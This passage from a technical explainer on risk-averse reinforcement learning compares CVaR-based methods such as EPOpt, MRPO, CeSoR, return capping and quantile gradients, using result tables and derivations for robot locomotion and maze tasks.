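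Both inequalities follow from the definition of "highest". They also put a floor under the loss. The mean of θ_ε is at least its own tail score, which is at least the tail score of θ₁. In the example with ten environments, policy A had the best mean and a worst-20% score of 50, so the winner at ε = 0.2 had to have a mean of at least 50. (It was B, with 79.)

The inequalities only compare each ε with ε = 1, and mean performance doesn't have to fall steadily as ε decreases. Suppose policy E earns 50 in five of ten environments and 100 in the other five, while policy F earns 40 in one and 60 in nine. At ε = 1, E has the higher average, 75 to 58. At ε = 0.5, only the worst five environments for each policy count, and F is better, 56 to 50. At ε = 0.1, only the worst one counts, and E is better again, 50 to 40. As ε falls, the mean of the chosen policy over all ten environments drops from 75 to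 58 and then returns to 75.

All this assumes that training finds the best policy for its objective and that the test environments follow the source distribution. Neither assumption holds in practice. Noisy training on a few runs can leave a policy worse even in the tail, but training on hard cases can also teach a skill that helps everywhere. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, the robot reached its goal more often and behaved more safely as ε fell from 0.9 to 0.1 (the paper's α is 1 − ε). The paper's explanation is that a robot that reliably avoids danger is more likely to complete a long route, so the two goals hardly conflict.

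### The hopper at eight values of ε

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hopper policies at eight values of ε while varying all four physical parameters, then tested each policy on a grid of parameter values. The last row of the table shows a policy trained only at the mean parameters.

| ε | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th | 25th | Median | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
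| 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 | 3,083 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 | 3,483 |
| 0.3 | 3,121 | 706 | 1,461 | 1,635 | 3,251 | 3,395 | 3,513 |
| 0.4 | 3,126 | 869 | 1,013 | 1,241 | 3,114 | 3,412 | 3,546 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 | 3,567 |
| 0.75 | 3,133 | 952 | 1,005 | 1,516 | 2,187 | 3,363 | 3,548 |
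| 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| Single environment | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 | 3,272 |

Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces the mean return by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile, from 1,354 to 2,848. The median and 90th percentile also fall by 5% to 6%, so the more robust policy gets a slightly lower return in ordinary conditions.

The doubling exaggerates the improvement. Returns form two groups, because the hopper either stays up and earns around 3,000 or falls and earns much less. With 2,500 as the dividing line, more than a quarter of returns are in the lower group at ε = 1, between 10% and 25% at ε = 0.2, and between 5% and 10% at ε = 0.1. The 10th percentile jumps once the share of falls drops below a tenth, even if the drop is small. Between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 it rises by 1,015, while the 5th percentile rises by only 91 and the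 25th hardly changes. Falls do become less common, but a smoother measure would show a more gradual improvement.

Lowering ε again, to 0.05, was a poor tradeoff. It raised the 5th percentile by 44 but lowered the mean by 174 and reduced every higher percentile in the table, including the 10th.

Moderate values of ε also helped little. The mean barely changes between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.75, and at ε = 0.5 the 5th percentile is 984, below the 1,198 of the policy trained for the mean. The theory allows this, since the best policy for the worst half can do worse in the worst twentieth, but the difference could also be due to chance.

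Most of the gain in the mean came from varying the environment rather than from lowering ε. Moving from a single environment to the whole source distribution at ε = 1 raised the mean from 1,710 to 3,224 and the 10th percentile by 940. Lowering ε to 0.1 added another 1,494 to the 10th percentile.

The table covers one task, and Rajeswaran and colleagues don't mention repeating the training, so differences of a few dozen points may be due to chance. If every grid point counts equally, the grid also gives extreme parameter values more weight than the source distribution does. Because of the warm start, the table shows only the effect of switching to each ε late in training. It also contains percentiles but not the tail means that EPOpt tries to raise.

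### Fewer runs behind each update

EPOpt keeps about εN of the N runs in each iteration, which is only 12 when N = 240 and ε = 0.05. If individual runs are equally noisy, the noise in their average is proportional to 1/√(εN), so it is about 4.5 times as large at ε = 0.05 as at ε = 1. Reducing it to the ε = 1 level would take 4,800 runs per iteration.

The cut-off also becomes less reliable. In a sample of 240 returns, the twelfth lowest is an estimate of the 5th percentile, but it typically lies between the true 2nd and 8th percentiles, so some updates train on a much more extreme tail than others.

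This leaves two explanations for the hopper's results at ε = 0.05. The best policy for the worst 5% may be that cautious, or 12 runs per update may have been too few to find a better one. Training at ε = 0.05 with 480 runs per iteration would help distinguish between them, because each update would then use 24 runs, as at ε = 0.1.

Luo and Delage also found slow learning more recently, when they trained an agent to balance a pendulum at ε = 0.2 with large random noise added to the reward on one side of the track. The plain CVaR gradient taught the agent to avoid the noisy side, but the agent learned more slowly than it did with most of the alternatives.

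Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *MBDP*, treat the loss of data as a cost to offset elsewhere. Their agent learns several models of its environment and trains on steps that the models generate. It discards the steps with the highest rewards in each state, which adds robustness but slows learning. It also discards the least accurate models, which speeds learning up at some expense of robustness. Writing ε for the share of steps kept, R for the largest reward and γ for the discount factor, they bound the change in expected return from discarding steps by

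$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(2-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound grows roughly as 1/ε, in line with their argument, but it is of little practical use for small tails. If rewards are never negative, no return can exceed R/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative when ε is below about 0.59.

### EPOpt on six tasks

*Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2021) criticises EPOpt for improving the worst case while lowering the average, because it discards every run above the cut-off. Their alternative, MRPO, starts from a lower bound on the return in the worst environment. The bound is the mean return over the training environments minus two penalties, one for how much those environments differ from the worst one and one for the size of the policy update. Raising the mean therefore also raises the guaranteed worst-case return,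 provided the training environments stay close enough to the worst.

In practice, MRPO samples 100 environments per iteration and runs the policy once in each. If p_w is the environment with the lowest return, the basic rule keeps an environment p when

$$\hat J(p) - \hat J(p_w) \;\ge\; \kappa\,\lVert p - p_w\rVert$$

where Ĵ is the observed return. An environment far from the worst one has to earn a much higher return to stay in the batch. At κ = 0 every environment qualifies, which is ordinary domain randomisation, and raising κ shifts attention towards the worst. (The experiments compared each environment with the worst 10%, because one bad environment may not resemble the others.)

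Jiang and colleagues compared MRPO with domain randomisation and with their own implementation of EPOpt at ε = 0.1. They trained each method four times per task. The table gives average returns in the training environments, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Task | Mean: randomisation | Mean: EPOpt | Mean: MRPO | Worst 10%: randomisation | Worst 10%: EPOpt | Worst 10%: MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
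| Walker | 2,300 | 1,210 | 2,060 | 1,700 | 1,070 | 1,880 |
| Hopper | 2,250 | 1,900 | 2,260 | 1,250 | 1,440 | 2,050 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,970 | 1,810 | 2,540 | 1,880 | 1,280 | 2,170 |
| Pendulum | 910 | 840 | 930 | 240 | 330 | 350 |
| Double pendulum | 8,250 | 9,220 | 9,190 | 1,350 | 5,450 | 5,140 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 960 | 790 | 990 |

EPOpt had a higher worst-10% return than domain randomisation in three tasks, and in one of them, the double pendulum, it also had a higher mean. In the walker, the half-cheetah and the cart-pole, it did worse on both measures. A trade-off between robustness and average performance can't explain these three losses, because a policy that maximised the worst-10% return would score at least as high on it as any policy trained for the mean. EPOpt must have fallen far short of that maximum. Noise may be part of the reason, since each update used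 ten runs, fewer than half as many as in the original hopper experiment.

MRPO had the best tail performance in five tasks, but it didn't remove the trade-off. Its mean was about 10% below that of domain randomisation in the walker and 15% below in the half-cheetah. Its guarantee that the worst case improves at every iteration assumes that the worst return changes little from one policy to the next. The designer also still has a parameter to choose, κ instead of ε. In the hopper, κ = 5 gave the best mean of the fixed values tested and κ = 60 the best tail performance, while raising κ gradually during training did best on both. Unlike ε, κ doesn't represent a share of environments, so the designer can set it only by trial.

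### Combining the mean and the tail

Another approach is to maximise the mean and require the tail to be good enough:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \qquad \text{subject to } \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) \ge \zeta$$

*Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa et al., 2019) uses this form with ε = 0.1. Training adds a penalty when the tail score is below the threshold ζ. The penalty's weight grows while the score is below ζ and shrinks once the score reaches it, so that training can then focus on improving the mean. Every run, including the good ones, contributes to the update.

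The experiments covered three simulated robots, each with a continuous and a discrete source distribution, with 36 training runs per method in each of the six cases. The proposed method produced policies with better tail scores than policies trained for the mean, and better mean scores than policies trained for the single worst case or with a version of EPOpt. Its target tail score, ζ, was set to the best that any of the other methods had reached, and its policies met that target in at least 35 of the 36 runs in each case.

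In one task, a hopper has to get past a block of ice, usually on a floor with good grip but occasionally on a slippery one. The policy trained for average performance leans far forward, which clears the block easily on the floor with good grip but makes the hopper slip and fall on the slippery one. The constrained policy keeps the torso upright. It hops onto the block and slides across when the floor has good grip, and stops in front of the block without falling when the floor is slippery.

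An engineer with a new task has no scores from other methods to use in setting the threshold ζ. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) instead sets it to a running average of the current ε-quantile. CVaR never exceeds the quantile, so the policy's CVaR generally stays slightly below the threshold, and the constraint keeps pushing the policy to improve its worst returns.

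A weighted sum needs no threshold. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,J_1(\theta) + \lambda\,J_\varepsilon(\theta)$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. For the policies in the worked example at ε = 0.2, A scores 90 − 40λ, B scores 79 − 4λ and C scores 72. A is best when λ is below about 0.31, and B is best above that.

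In the dual form, the adversary can now multiply an environment's probability by any factor from 1 − λ to 1 − λ + λ/ε. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, tail environments count 5.5 times as much as usual and the rest count half as much. Under pure CVaR, these weights would be 10 and 0. The mixed weights protect less against a changed mix of environments, but they make the updates less noisy. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 240 runs with these weights are equivalent to about 74 equally weighted runs, compared with 24 under pure CVaR.

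The weighted objective is NP-hard to optimise exactly, so Lobo and colleagues tested an approximate method on a simulator of cancer treatment, with 100 sampled patient models for training and another 50 for testing. On the training models, raising λ improved the tail and lowering it improved the mean. This pattern did not quite hold on the test models, so λ doesn't precisely control performance on new environments.

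### Conditions outside the training range

A small ε should be most useful when the target environment differs from the training environments. Zeng and Dixit trained a four-legged robot in simulation on flat ground. They used their constrained method at five values of ε from 0.05 to 0.75, and ordinary PPO to optimize the mean return. They trained ten policies per setting and tested them in eight altered simulations.

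In four of these (drifting velocity readings, delayed commands, rough ground and random pushes), smaller values of ε gave a higher mean and a better tail. Policies trained at ε = 0.05 earned nearly twice as much reward as those trained for the mean when velocity readings drifted or commands were delayed. Setting ε to 0.25 worked best with reduced friction and with outdated observations. PPO did best with altered motor gains and on a slope, the two conditions that Zeng and Dixit describe as closest to training.

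They then ran three of the policies on a physical robot, testing each policy 15 times on each terrain. The grass terrain was artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath.

| Terrain | Measure | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.25 | Mean (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat | Reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | Success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp | Reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
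| Grass | Success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass | Reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

The most cautious policy took short steps, which kept it upright on the grass but sometimes left it unable to climb the ramp. PPO moved fast and lost its balance on unexpected contact. With 15 trials, the gap between 70% and 55% on the ramp is about two runs, so the ranking of the two robust policies is uncertain, though the advantage of either over PPO is clearer.

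No single ε performed best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among the trained policies by trying them and favouring those with high returns. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On grass, it ruled out the ε = 0.05 policy, which fell least often, because the selection rule is based only on reward. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the rule does not account for the risk of each attempt. It also requires a robot that can survive a few bad trials.

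### The width of the source distribution

An engineer can also make a policy more cautious by widening the ranges of the environment parameters. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares three range widths for a 180 cm humanoid robot. The policies were trained for mean performance and tested on forward walking in a different simulator at standard parameter values.

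| Range | Friction and link mass (× normal) | Motor strength | Delay | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | up to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | up to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | up to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The narrow range performed worst, presumably because the second simulator differed from the first by more than the policy had learned to handle. The wide range produced a more conservative policy, with an error about a third larger than at the reference setting. Sideways and turning speeds hardly depended on the range.

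A simple model shows how ε interacts with the width of the training distribution. Suppose torso mass is uniformly distributed within a distance w of its central value, and returns fall in proportion to that distance. The worst fraction ε then consists of the masses furthest from the centre, and their average distance is (1 − ε/2)w. With w = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 1.9. Training for the mean uses all the masses, whose average distance is w/2, so it would need w = 3.8 to reach the same value. An engineer who uses both w = 3.8 and ε = 0.1 raises the average distance to 3.6, and may get a far more cautious policy than intended.

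The two controls aren't interchangeable, however. Training on the tail focuses on the environments where the policy currently does worst, whereas training on a wide range uses most runs on environments the policy may already handle. But no ε gives weight to a torso outside the range. When Cha and colleagues tested the reference policies with the ranges extended by 10% and more variation in ground friction, the success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.5%. Tail training may help somewhat outside the training range. Hiraoka and colleagues tested their half-cheetah, walker and hopper policies on ranges wider than the training ones, and the constrained policies outperformed the mean-trained policies when the ranges were much wider.

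The interaction also means that the performance loss at a given ε under one source distribution can't be assumed to hold under another. The hopper's 5% loss at ε = 0.1 is specific to the ranges Rajeswaran and colleagues chose.

### Choosing ε

It makes sense to settle the ranges first, since ε only redistributes weight within them. Three quantities then narrow the choice.

- **Expected shift.** If some environments could be k times as common in use as in training, the 1/ε guarantee calls for an ε of at most 1/k.
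- **Unsolvable environments.** If a share u of environments is unsolvable and the engineer wants the worst fraction s of the solvable ones to count, ε should be u + s(1 − u).
- **Sample budget.** About N(ε − u) runs per update then come from solvable tail environments. The hopper did well with 24 and less well with 12, which is only a rough guide for other tasks.

Suppose slippery floors could be eight times as common among customers as in the simulator, and 4% of the simulated floors are impossible to walk on. Protecting against that shift requires s = 1/8 = 0.125, so ε = 0.04 + 0.125 × 0.96 = 0.16. With 240 runs per iteration, about 38 are in the tail and about 29 of those are useful, which is probably enough. With 60 runs, only about 7 would be useful, so the engineer would have to collect more runs, accept protection against a smaller shift, or add some weight on the mean.

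These figures give a starting point, but the best ε also depends on how much return the robust policy loses elsewhere, which an engineer can learn only by training it. With enough compute for several training runs, an engineer could try the calculated value, one about twice as large, and ε = 1, then compare the resulting policies at the same ε on held-out environments. If the policy trained at ε = 1 has better tail returns, it makes sense to fix the training before lowering ε further.

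## Why can training on the worst runs stall, and what fixes it?

Training on the worst runs can stall for two reasons. First, each update discards the successful runs, so nothing reinforces a good strategy that the agent has just begun to try. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al.) calls this "blindness to success". Second, if more than a fraction ε of runs tie at the lowest return, the gradient is zero and learning stops. The main fixes are to lower ε gradually, add a second policy, cap high returns, or learn from quantiles as well as from the tail.

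### Both failures in the Guarded Maze

The Guarded Maze is the maze with a guarded shortcut described earlier, where a guard is present in 20% of runs and charges 32 on average. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each of the first 32 steps costs 1. The agent cannot tell in advance whether the guard is there. Greenberg and colleagues trained agents that ended up with three different strategies:

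| Strategy | Mean return | CVaR at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Short path through the guarded zone | 4 | −63 |
| Long path around it | 2 | −7 |
| Wandering, without reaching the zone or the target | −32 | −32 |

The long path is the best strategy at ε = 0.05, but the basic CVaR gradient taught the agent to wander. Each update sampled 400 runs and used the worst 20. At first about 70% of runs took the short path and 10% the long one. The worst 20 included runs in which the guard charged a high fee, so training made the short path rarer. Long-path runs then rose to as much as 50% of a batch, but none was ever among the worst 20. The updates moved the agent away from the guard without favouring the long path over wandering.

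The second failure came after about ten updates, when the worst 20 runs in most batches were all wandering runs with a return of exactly −32. The CVaR gradient multiplies each run's contribution by R − q, its return minus the quantile. Both were −32, so every weight was zero. The better runs had already been discarded, so the gradient was zero too. In one later batch, about 90% of runs tied at −32.

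The true gradient was zero, so a more accurate estimate would not have helped. As long as more than 5% of runs return −32 and none return less, the CVaR at ε = 0.05 is −32. Wandering would have to fall from 90% of runs to below 5% before the CVaR changed.

Ties are most likely in tasks with few distinct outcomes. They should be rare for the hopper, since its return depends on exactly when it falls and how far it has travelled. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gradient was zero for most of training in a simplified maze. The problem also affects methods other than policy gradients. Greenberg and colleagues trained an agent that learned the whole distribution of returns and chose actions by their CVaR, and it too ended with a return of −32.

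### The odds of escaping a tie

A batch can escape by luck if it happens to contain unusually few tied runs. The sample quantile then lies above the tied return, the tied runs get negative weights, and the update makes them rarer. Greenberg and colleagues proved a limit on how likely this is:

$$P(\text{escape within } n \text{ updates}) \;\le\; n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\varepsilon)^2}$$

Here n is the number of updates, N is the number of runs in each update, and β is the probability that a run ends in the tie. β must be greater than ε.

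Suppose N = 400, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.25. A batch then contains 100 tied runs on average, but an escape requires 20 or fewer. The exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32, so the chance of escape in one update is at most e^−32, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Over a million updates, the chance of any escape is below 10⁻⁷.

The proof first bounds the chance that a single batch escapes. The exponential term in this bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample proportion is likely to stray from the true probability. If the batch doesn't escape, the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, so the next batch has the same chance of escaping. Adding up these chances over n updates gives the factor n.

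Larger batches make escape less likely, because escape depends on drawing an unrepresentative sample. For the 250 updates in the maze experiment, the bound on the probability of escape drops below 1% once slightly more than 16% of runs tie. If β is only slightly above ε, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The theorem also assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. Many optimisers violate this assumption because their momentum keeps moving the policy in the direction of earlier gradients, but in the maze experiment this movement was not enough to escape.

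Both failures come from ranking single runs. If an algorithm instead ranked guard settings, using several runs of each, the tail would contain the expensive settings, and runs that take the long path would outscore both alternatives in those settings.

### Lowering ε gradually

Greenberg and colleagues' first repair, soft risk, starts at ε = 1 and lowers it in a straight line. At update m of M, training uses

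$$\varepsilon_m \;=\; \max\Big(\varepsilon,\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Big)$$

so it reaches the target after 80% of the updates and stays there. With ε near 1, the batch includes runs with returns above any tie, so the gradient doesn't vanish. EPOpt's warm start has a similar purpose but switches abruptly.

In the maze, soft risk on its own led the agent to take the short path, and a rough calculation shows why. The short path's mean return of 4 includes an average penalty of 6.4 from the guard, so it returns about 10.4 when there is no guard. For ε of at least 0.2, its CVaR is then about 10.4 − 6.4/ε. If the long path always returned 2, it would become the better choice only when ε fell below 0.76. The schedule reaches that value after about 50 of the 250 updates. Until then, training favours the short path, and by the time ε is low enough to discourage it, the agent no longer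 tries the long one.

The full algorithm, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft Risk), therefore adds a sampler that makes risky conditions, such as a guard that imposes a large penalty, more common during training. The short path then does badly even while ε is high. CeSoR learned the long path, but neither soft risk nor the sampler did on its own.

CeSoR also did well in two other tasks, both at ε = 0.01:

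- **Driving.** The agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of runs was 28% lower than that of the other methods, and it avoided the rare collisions that occurred under training for the mean. The basic CVaR gradient did worse than training for the mean, even on CVaR.
- **Server allocation.** The agent adds or removes servers as requests arrive, with a sudden peak about once in 72 runs. The basic CVaR gradient led it to keep eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR usually kept five and added more during peaks. CeSoR's tail cost was 17% lower and its average cost 33% lower.

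The main limitation of CeSoR is that it requires a designer who can control at least some of the training conditions. This is usually possible in a simulator but often not elsewhere.

### Mixing two policies

Luo and colleagues' method, MIX, doesn't require control of the environment. It assumes that an agent needs to be cautious only in some states. A driver on an empty road, for instance, can drive in the same way whether or not they are averse to risk. The policy is a mixture:

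$$\pi(a\mid s) \;=\; w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s) + (1-w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s)$$

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy trained for the mean, π′ is an adjustable policy, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. The risk-neutral policy learns from a store of all past runs, so training no longer wastes the successful ones. It also leads the agent to the goal often enough to break up the ties among the worst returns.

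The maze suits this approach well because the safe route differs from the shortest one mainly at the start. After training, w was high only near the starting cell. The basic CVaR gradient failed in this maze, while MIX learned the safe route, although MIX was given an optimal risk-neutral policy in advance.

In other tasks, MIX had to learn the risk-neutral part during training. In one, a lunar lander received an extra, large random reward for landing on the right. The lander trained with MIX earned about as much as one trained for the mean, but landed on the left more often. In other tasks, two simulated running robots received noisy rewards on one side of the starting point. They stayed near the start when trained with the basic CVaR gradient, but ran away from the noisy side when trained with MIX.

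Training the risk-neutral policy first and then freezing it gave worse results in the lunar lander. Luo and colleagues suggest that such a policy is trained mostly on states along its own route and may act poorly near the safer one. MIX can also fail when avoiding risk and raising the mean return require opposite actions. When Mead and colleagues added an average bonus of 70 for landing on the noisy right side, MIX learned the risk-neutral policy.

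### Capping returns

Mead and colleagues propose return capping, which trains on every run but counts any return above a cap C as C. The objective is the mean of min(R, C), where R is a run's return. If C is the ε-quantile of the returns of the best CVaR policy, this objective has the same optimum as CVaR.

The proof writes the mean as an integral over quantiles and splits it at ε:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(R,C)] \;=\; \int_0^{\varepsilon}\min(\mathrm{VaR}_u,C)\,du+\int_{\varepsilon}^{1}\min(\mathrm{VaR}_u,C)\,du \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\mathrm{CVaR}^*_\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,C$$

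where CVaR* is the highest CVaR of any policy. The first integral is at most ε times the policy's own CVaR, because capping can only lower returns, and no policy's CVaR exceeds CVaR*. The second is at most (1 − ε)C, because no capped return exceeds C. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits. Its quantiles below ε are at most C, so the cap leaves them alone, and those above ε are at least C, so each counts as exactly C. Any other policy with the same capped mean must also reach both limits, so its CVaR must equal CVaR*.

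Capping is Rockafellar and Uryasev's form of CVaR with the threshold y fixed at C, since min(R, C) = C − (C − R)⁺. Instead of giving a single reward at the end of the run, however, Mead and colleagues spread it over the steps. If S_t is the total reward up to step t, the adjusted reward is

$$r'_t \;=\; \min(S_t,C)-\min(S_{t-1},C)$$

The agent therefore gets feedback during the run. These rewards add up correctly only without discounting.

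The betting game shows how this helps. An agent starts with 16 tokens and places six bets, each a multiple of one eighth of its current tokens. It wins the amount it bet with probability 0.8 and loses it otherwise. The return is the total gain. The table compares four simple plans at ε = 0.2, with a cap of 16.

| Plan | Mean gain | CVaR (worst 20%) | Capped mean (C = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
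| Make a single bet of 2 tokens | 1.2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| Bet an eighth six times | 8.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Bet everything every time | 252.4 | −16 | −7.6 |

The CVaR gradient can get stuck at betting nothing. A single small bet loses 20% of the time, so it fills the whole tail with losses and lowers the CVaR. Six small bets raise it, because wins usually make up for a loss, but an agent that changes its policy gradually has to pass through the single bet first. The capped mean rises at each of these steps and still ranks betting everything last. In Mead and colleagues' experiment, the basic CVaR gradient led the agent to bet almost nothing, while return capping reached a higher CVaR than either baseline.

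The ideal cap depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so training estimates the cap by moving C part of the way towards the current policy's ε-quantile after each update. This alone could bring the trap back, because if the agent bets nothing, its quantile is 0, and with C = 0 its wins no longer count. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap, which must not exceed the best policy's quantile. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe choice, because it can't exceed the best policy's CVaR, which can't exceed the best policy's quantile. They suggest a value slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, assuming the best policy does better.

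No single rule for the minimum cap worked in every task. Setting it to the best policy's own quantile worked best in the betting game, where that quantile was a gain of 16, but worst in two guarded mazes, because the agent settled on the short path before finding the long one. With a much lower cap, routes of very different lengths initially counted as equally good, which left the agent free to explore. In the lunar lander, a low cap was unreliable, so Mead and colleagues set the cap to the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 steps to train.

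With a suitable minimum cap, return capping found the long path in all six attempts at the harder Guarded Maze, while CVaR-PPO, the EPOpt-like method, had found it in only two of six. Each step in that maze subtracts 1 from the return, with no limit on the total penalty. In a grid version, both methods found the long path consistently, but CVaR-PPO needed about twice as many steps.

### Adding quantile gradients

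Luo and Delage keep the CVaR objective but estimate part of its gradient in another way. CVaR is the average of the quantiles up to ε, so they write the objective as

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim U[0,\varepsilon]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\big]$$

where ω is between 0 and 1 and u is drawn uniformly from 0 to ε. Both terms equal CVaR, so ω doesn't change which policy is best. It determines how much of the update comes from the basic CVaR gradient and how much from the quantiles.

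Quantiles allow dynamic programming because the best u-quantile from a state can be computed from the next reward and the best quantiles of the possible next states. A network can therefore use every step of every run, including the successful ones, to learn v(s, u), the u-quantile of future return from state s.

The policy update then compares each action with this prediction. In its simplest form, the action's advantage is

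$$A \;=\; u-P\big(r+\gamma\,v(s',U)<v(s,u)\big)$$

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and U is a random level between 0 and 1. At u = 0.1, the return should fall below the predicted quantile 10% of the time. If an action reduces this to 4%, its advantage is 0.06 and the update makes it more likely.

After each step, the algorithm subtracts the reward from the target return and finds the level at which the next state's quantile reaches the remainder. A large reward leaves a smaller remainder, so the level falls.

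Luo and Delage tested the method in a maze, the lunar lander and the pendulum, with ten training attempts each. In the maze, it quickly and reliably learned the safe route. In the other two tasks, it had the highest CVaR of all the methods, and in the lunar lander it was the only one that eventually landed on the left almost every time.

The method requires an additional network, and nobody has proved that the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point. Luo and Delage therefore reduced ω from 0.5 to 0 during training in the lunar lander and pendulum experiments, so that the later updates used only the basic CVaR gradient. This preserves the convergence guarantee of the basic gradient, but the quantile updates must already have moved the policy away from any tie.

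### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results

Return capping did less well in Luo and Delage's tests than in Mead and colleagues'. In the maze, it earned high returns but did not always learn the safe route. In the pendulum, it failed to avoid the noisy side consistently. The two papers share a grid maze and a lunar lander, but with different settings:

| | Mead and colleagues | Luo and Delage |
|---|---|---|
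| ε in the maze | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cap in the maze | Estimated, with a low minimum | Fixed at the best policy's quantile |
| Cap in the lunar lander | Estimated, with a minimum of 200 | Fixed at 270 |
| Average bonus for landing on the right | 70 | 0 |
| Data per update in the maze | 1,000 steps | 20 runs |
| Updates | PPO, reusing each batch in the maze | Each batch used once |

The cap probably explains much of the difference in the maze. Luo and Delage used the value the theory recommends, which Mead and colleagues had found to be the worst setting in their own mazes. In the lunar lander, they tried caps between 230 and 290, so they did not test the minimum of 200 that Mead and colleagues had used for their main comparison.

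Their lunar lander was also an easier test of caution. Without the bonus, landing on the left doesn't lower the average return, so a policy can have both the best mean and the best CVaR. No one has yet tested the quantile method on the harder version with the bonus, where MIX failed and return capping succeeded.

The 2026 results therefore show that quantile gradients work well with small batches and don't need a cap, but not that they outperform well-tuned return capping. A fairer comparison would try several minimum caps, including low ones, and count the runs needed to choose between them.

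Researchers are also trying to do without both the cap and the extra network. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) studies agents that only decide when to stop a random process, and finds the same blindness to success. Its method combines a gradually changing ε with a smooth penalty at each time step, and estimates the quantile directly from each batch.

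## How can hard environments be found without running them all?

At ε = 0.1, EPOpt uses 216 of its 240 runs only to identify the worst 24. But in a simulator, the engineer sets the environment parameters before each run, so a program that can predict where the policy will do badly can run mainly those environments. Some methods fit a new model in each iteration to predict returns from the parameters. Others gradually shift the distribution they sample environments from, and others train a network on earlier results to predict difficulty.

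### What direct sampling would save

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and colleagues proved that sampling only from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most ε times its usual value. Let g be one run's contribution to the gradient for a single network weight, and let ḡ be its mean over the tail. When environments come from the source distribution, a run counts with probability ε, and the estimate divides by ε to compensate. With N runs, the two variances are

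$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{source}}=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2\mid \text{tail}]}{\varepsilon}-\bar g^{\,2}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{tail}}=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}[g^2\mid \text{tail}]-\bar g^{\,2}\Big)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{source}}$$

At ε = 0.1, 24 runs from the tail are at least as informative as 240 from the source distribution. The proof assumes that the exact quantile is known and that all sampled environments come from the tail. In practice the tail changes with the policy and has to be estimated, so the real saving is smaller.

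Choosing environments in advance also removes the bias that EPOpt introduces by ranking single runs. Luck during a run can't affect whether the program uses that run, so successes in hard environments stay in the batch. The remaining error comes from which environments the program picks.

### Fitting returns with a bandit

Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019), in *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search*, replaced most of EPOpt's runs with predictions. Their method, EffAcTS (Efficient Active Trajectory Sampling), fits the policy's return as a polynomial in the environment parameters. Each iteration has four steps:

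1. A bandit algorithm, which balances trying uncertain options against repeating profitable ones, picks an environment and runs the policy there. Its payoff is the negative of the return, so it favours environments where the policy does badly.
2. The algorithm refits the polynomial and picks again, until it has used N_B runs.
3. The program draws N_C/ε parameter settings from the source distribution and predicts the return for each.
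4. It runs the policy only in the N_C settings with the lowest predictions, and trains on those runs.

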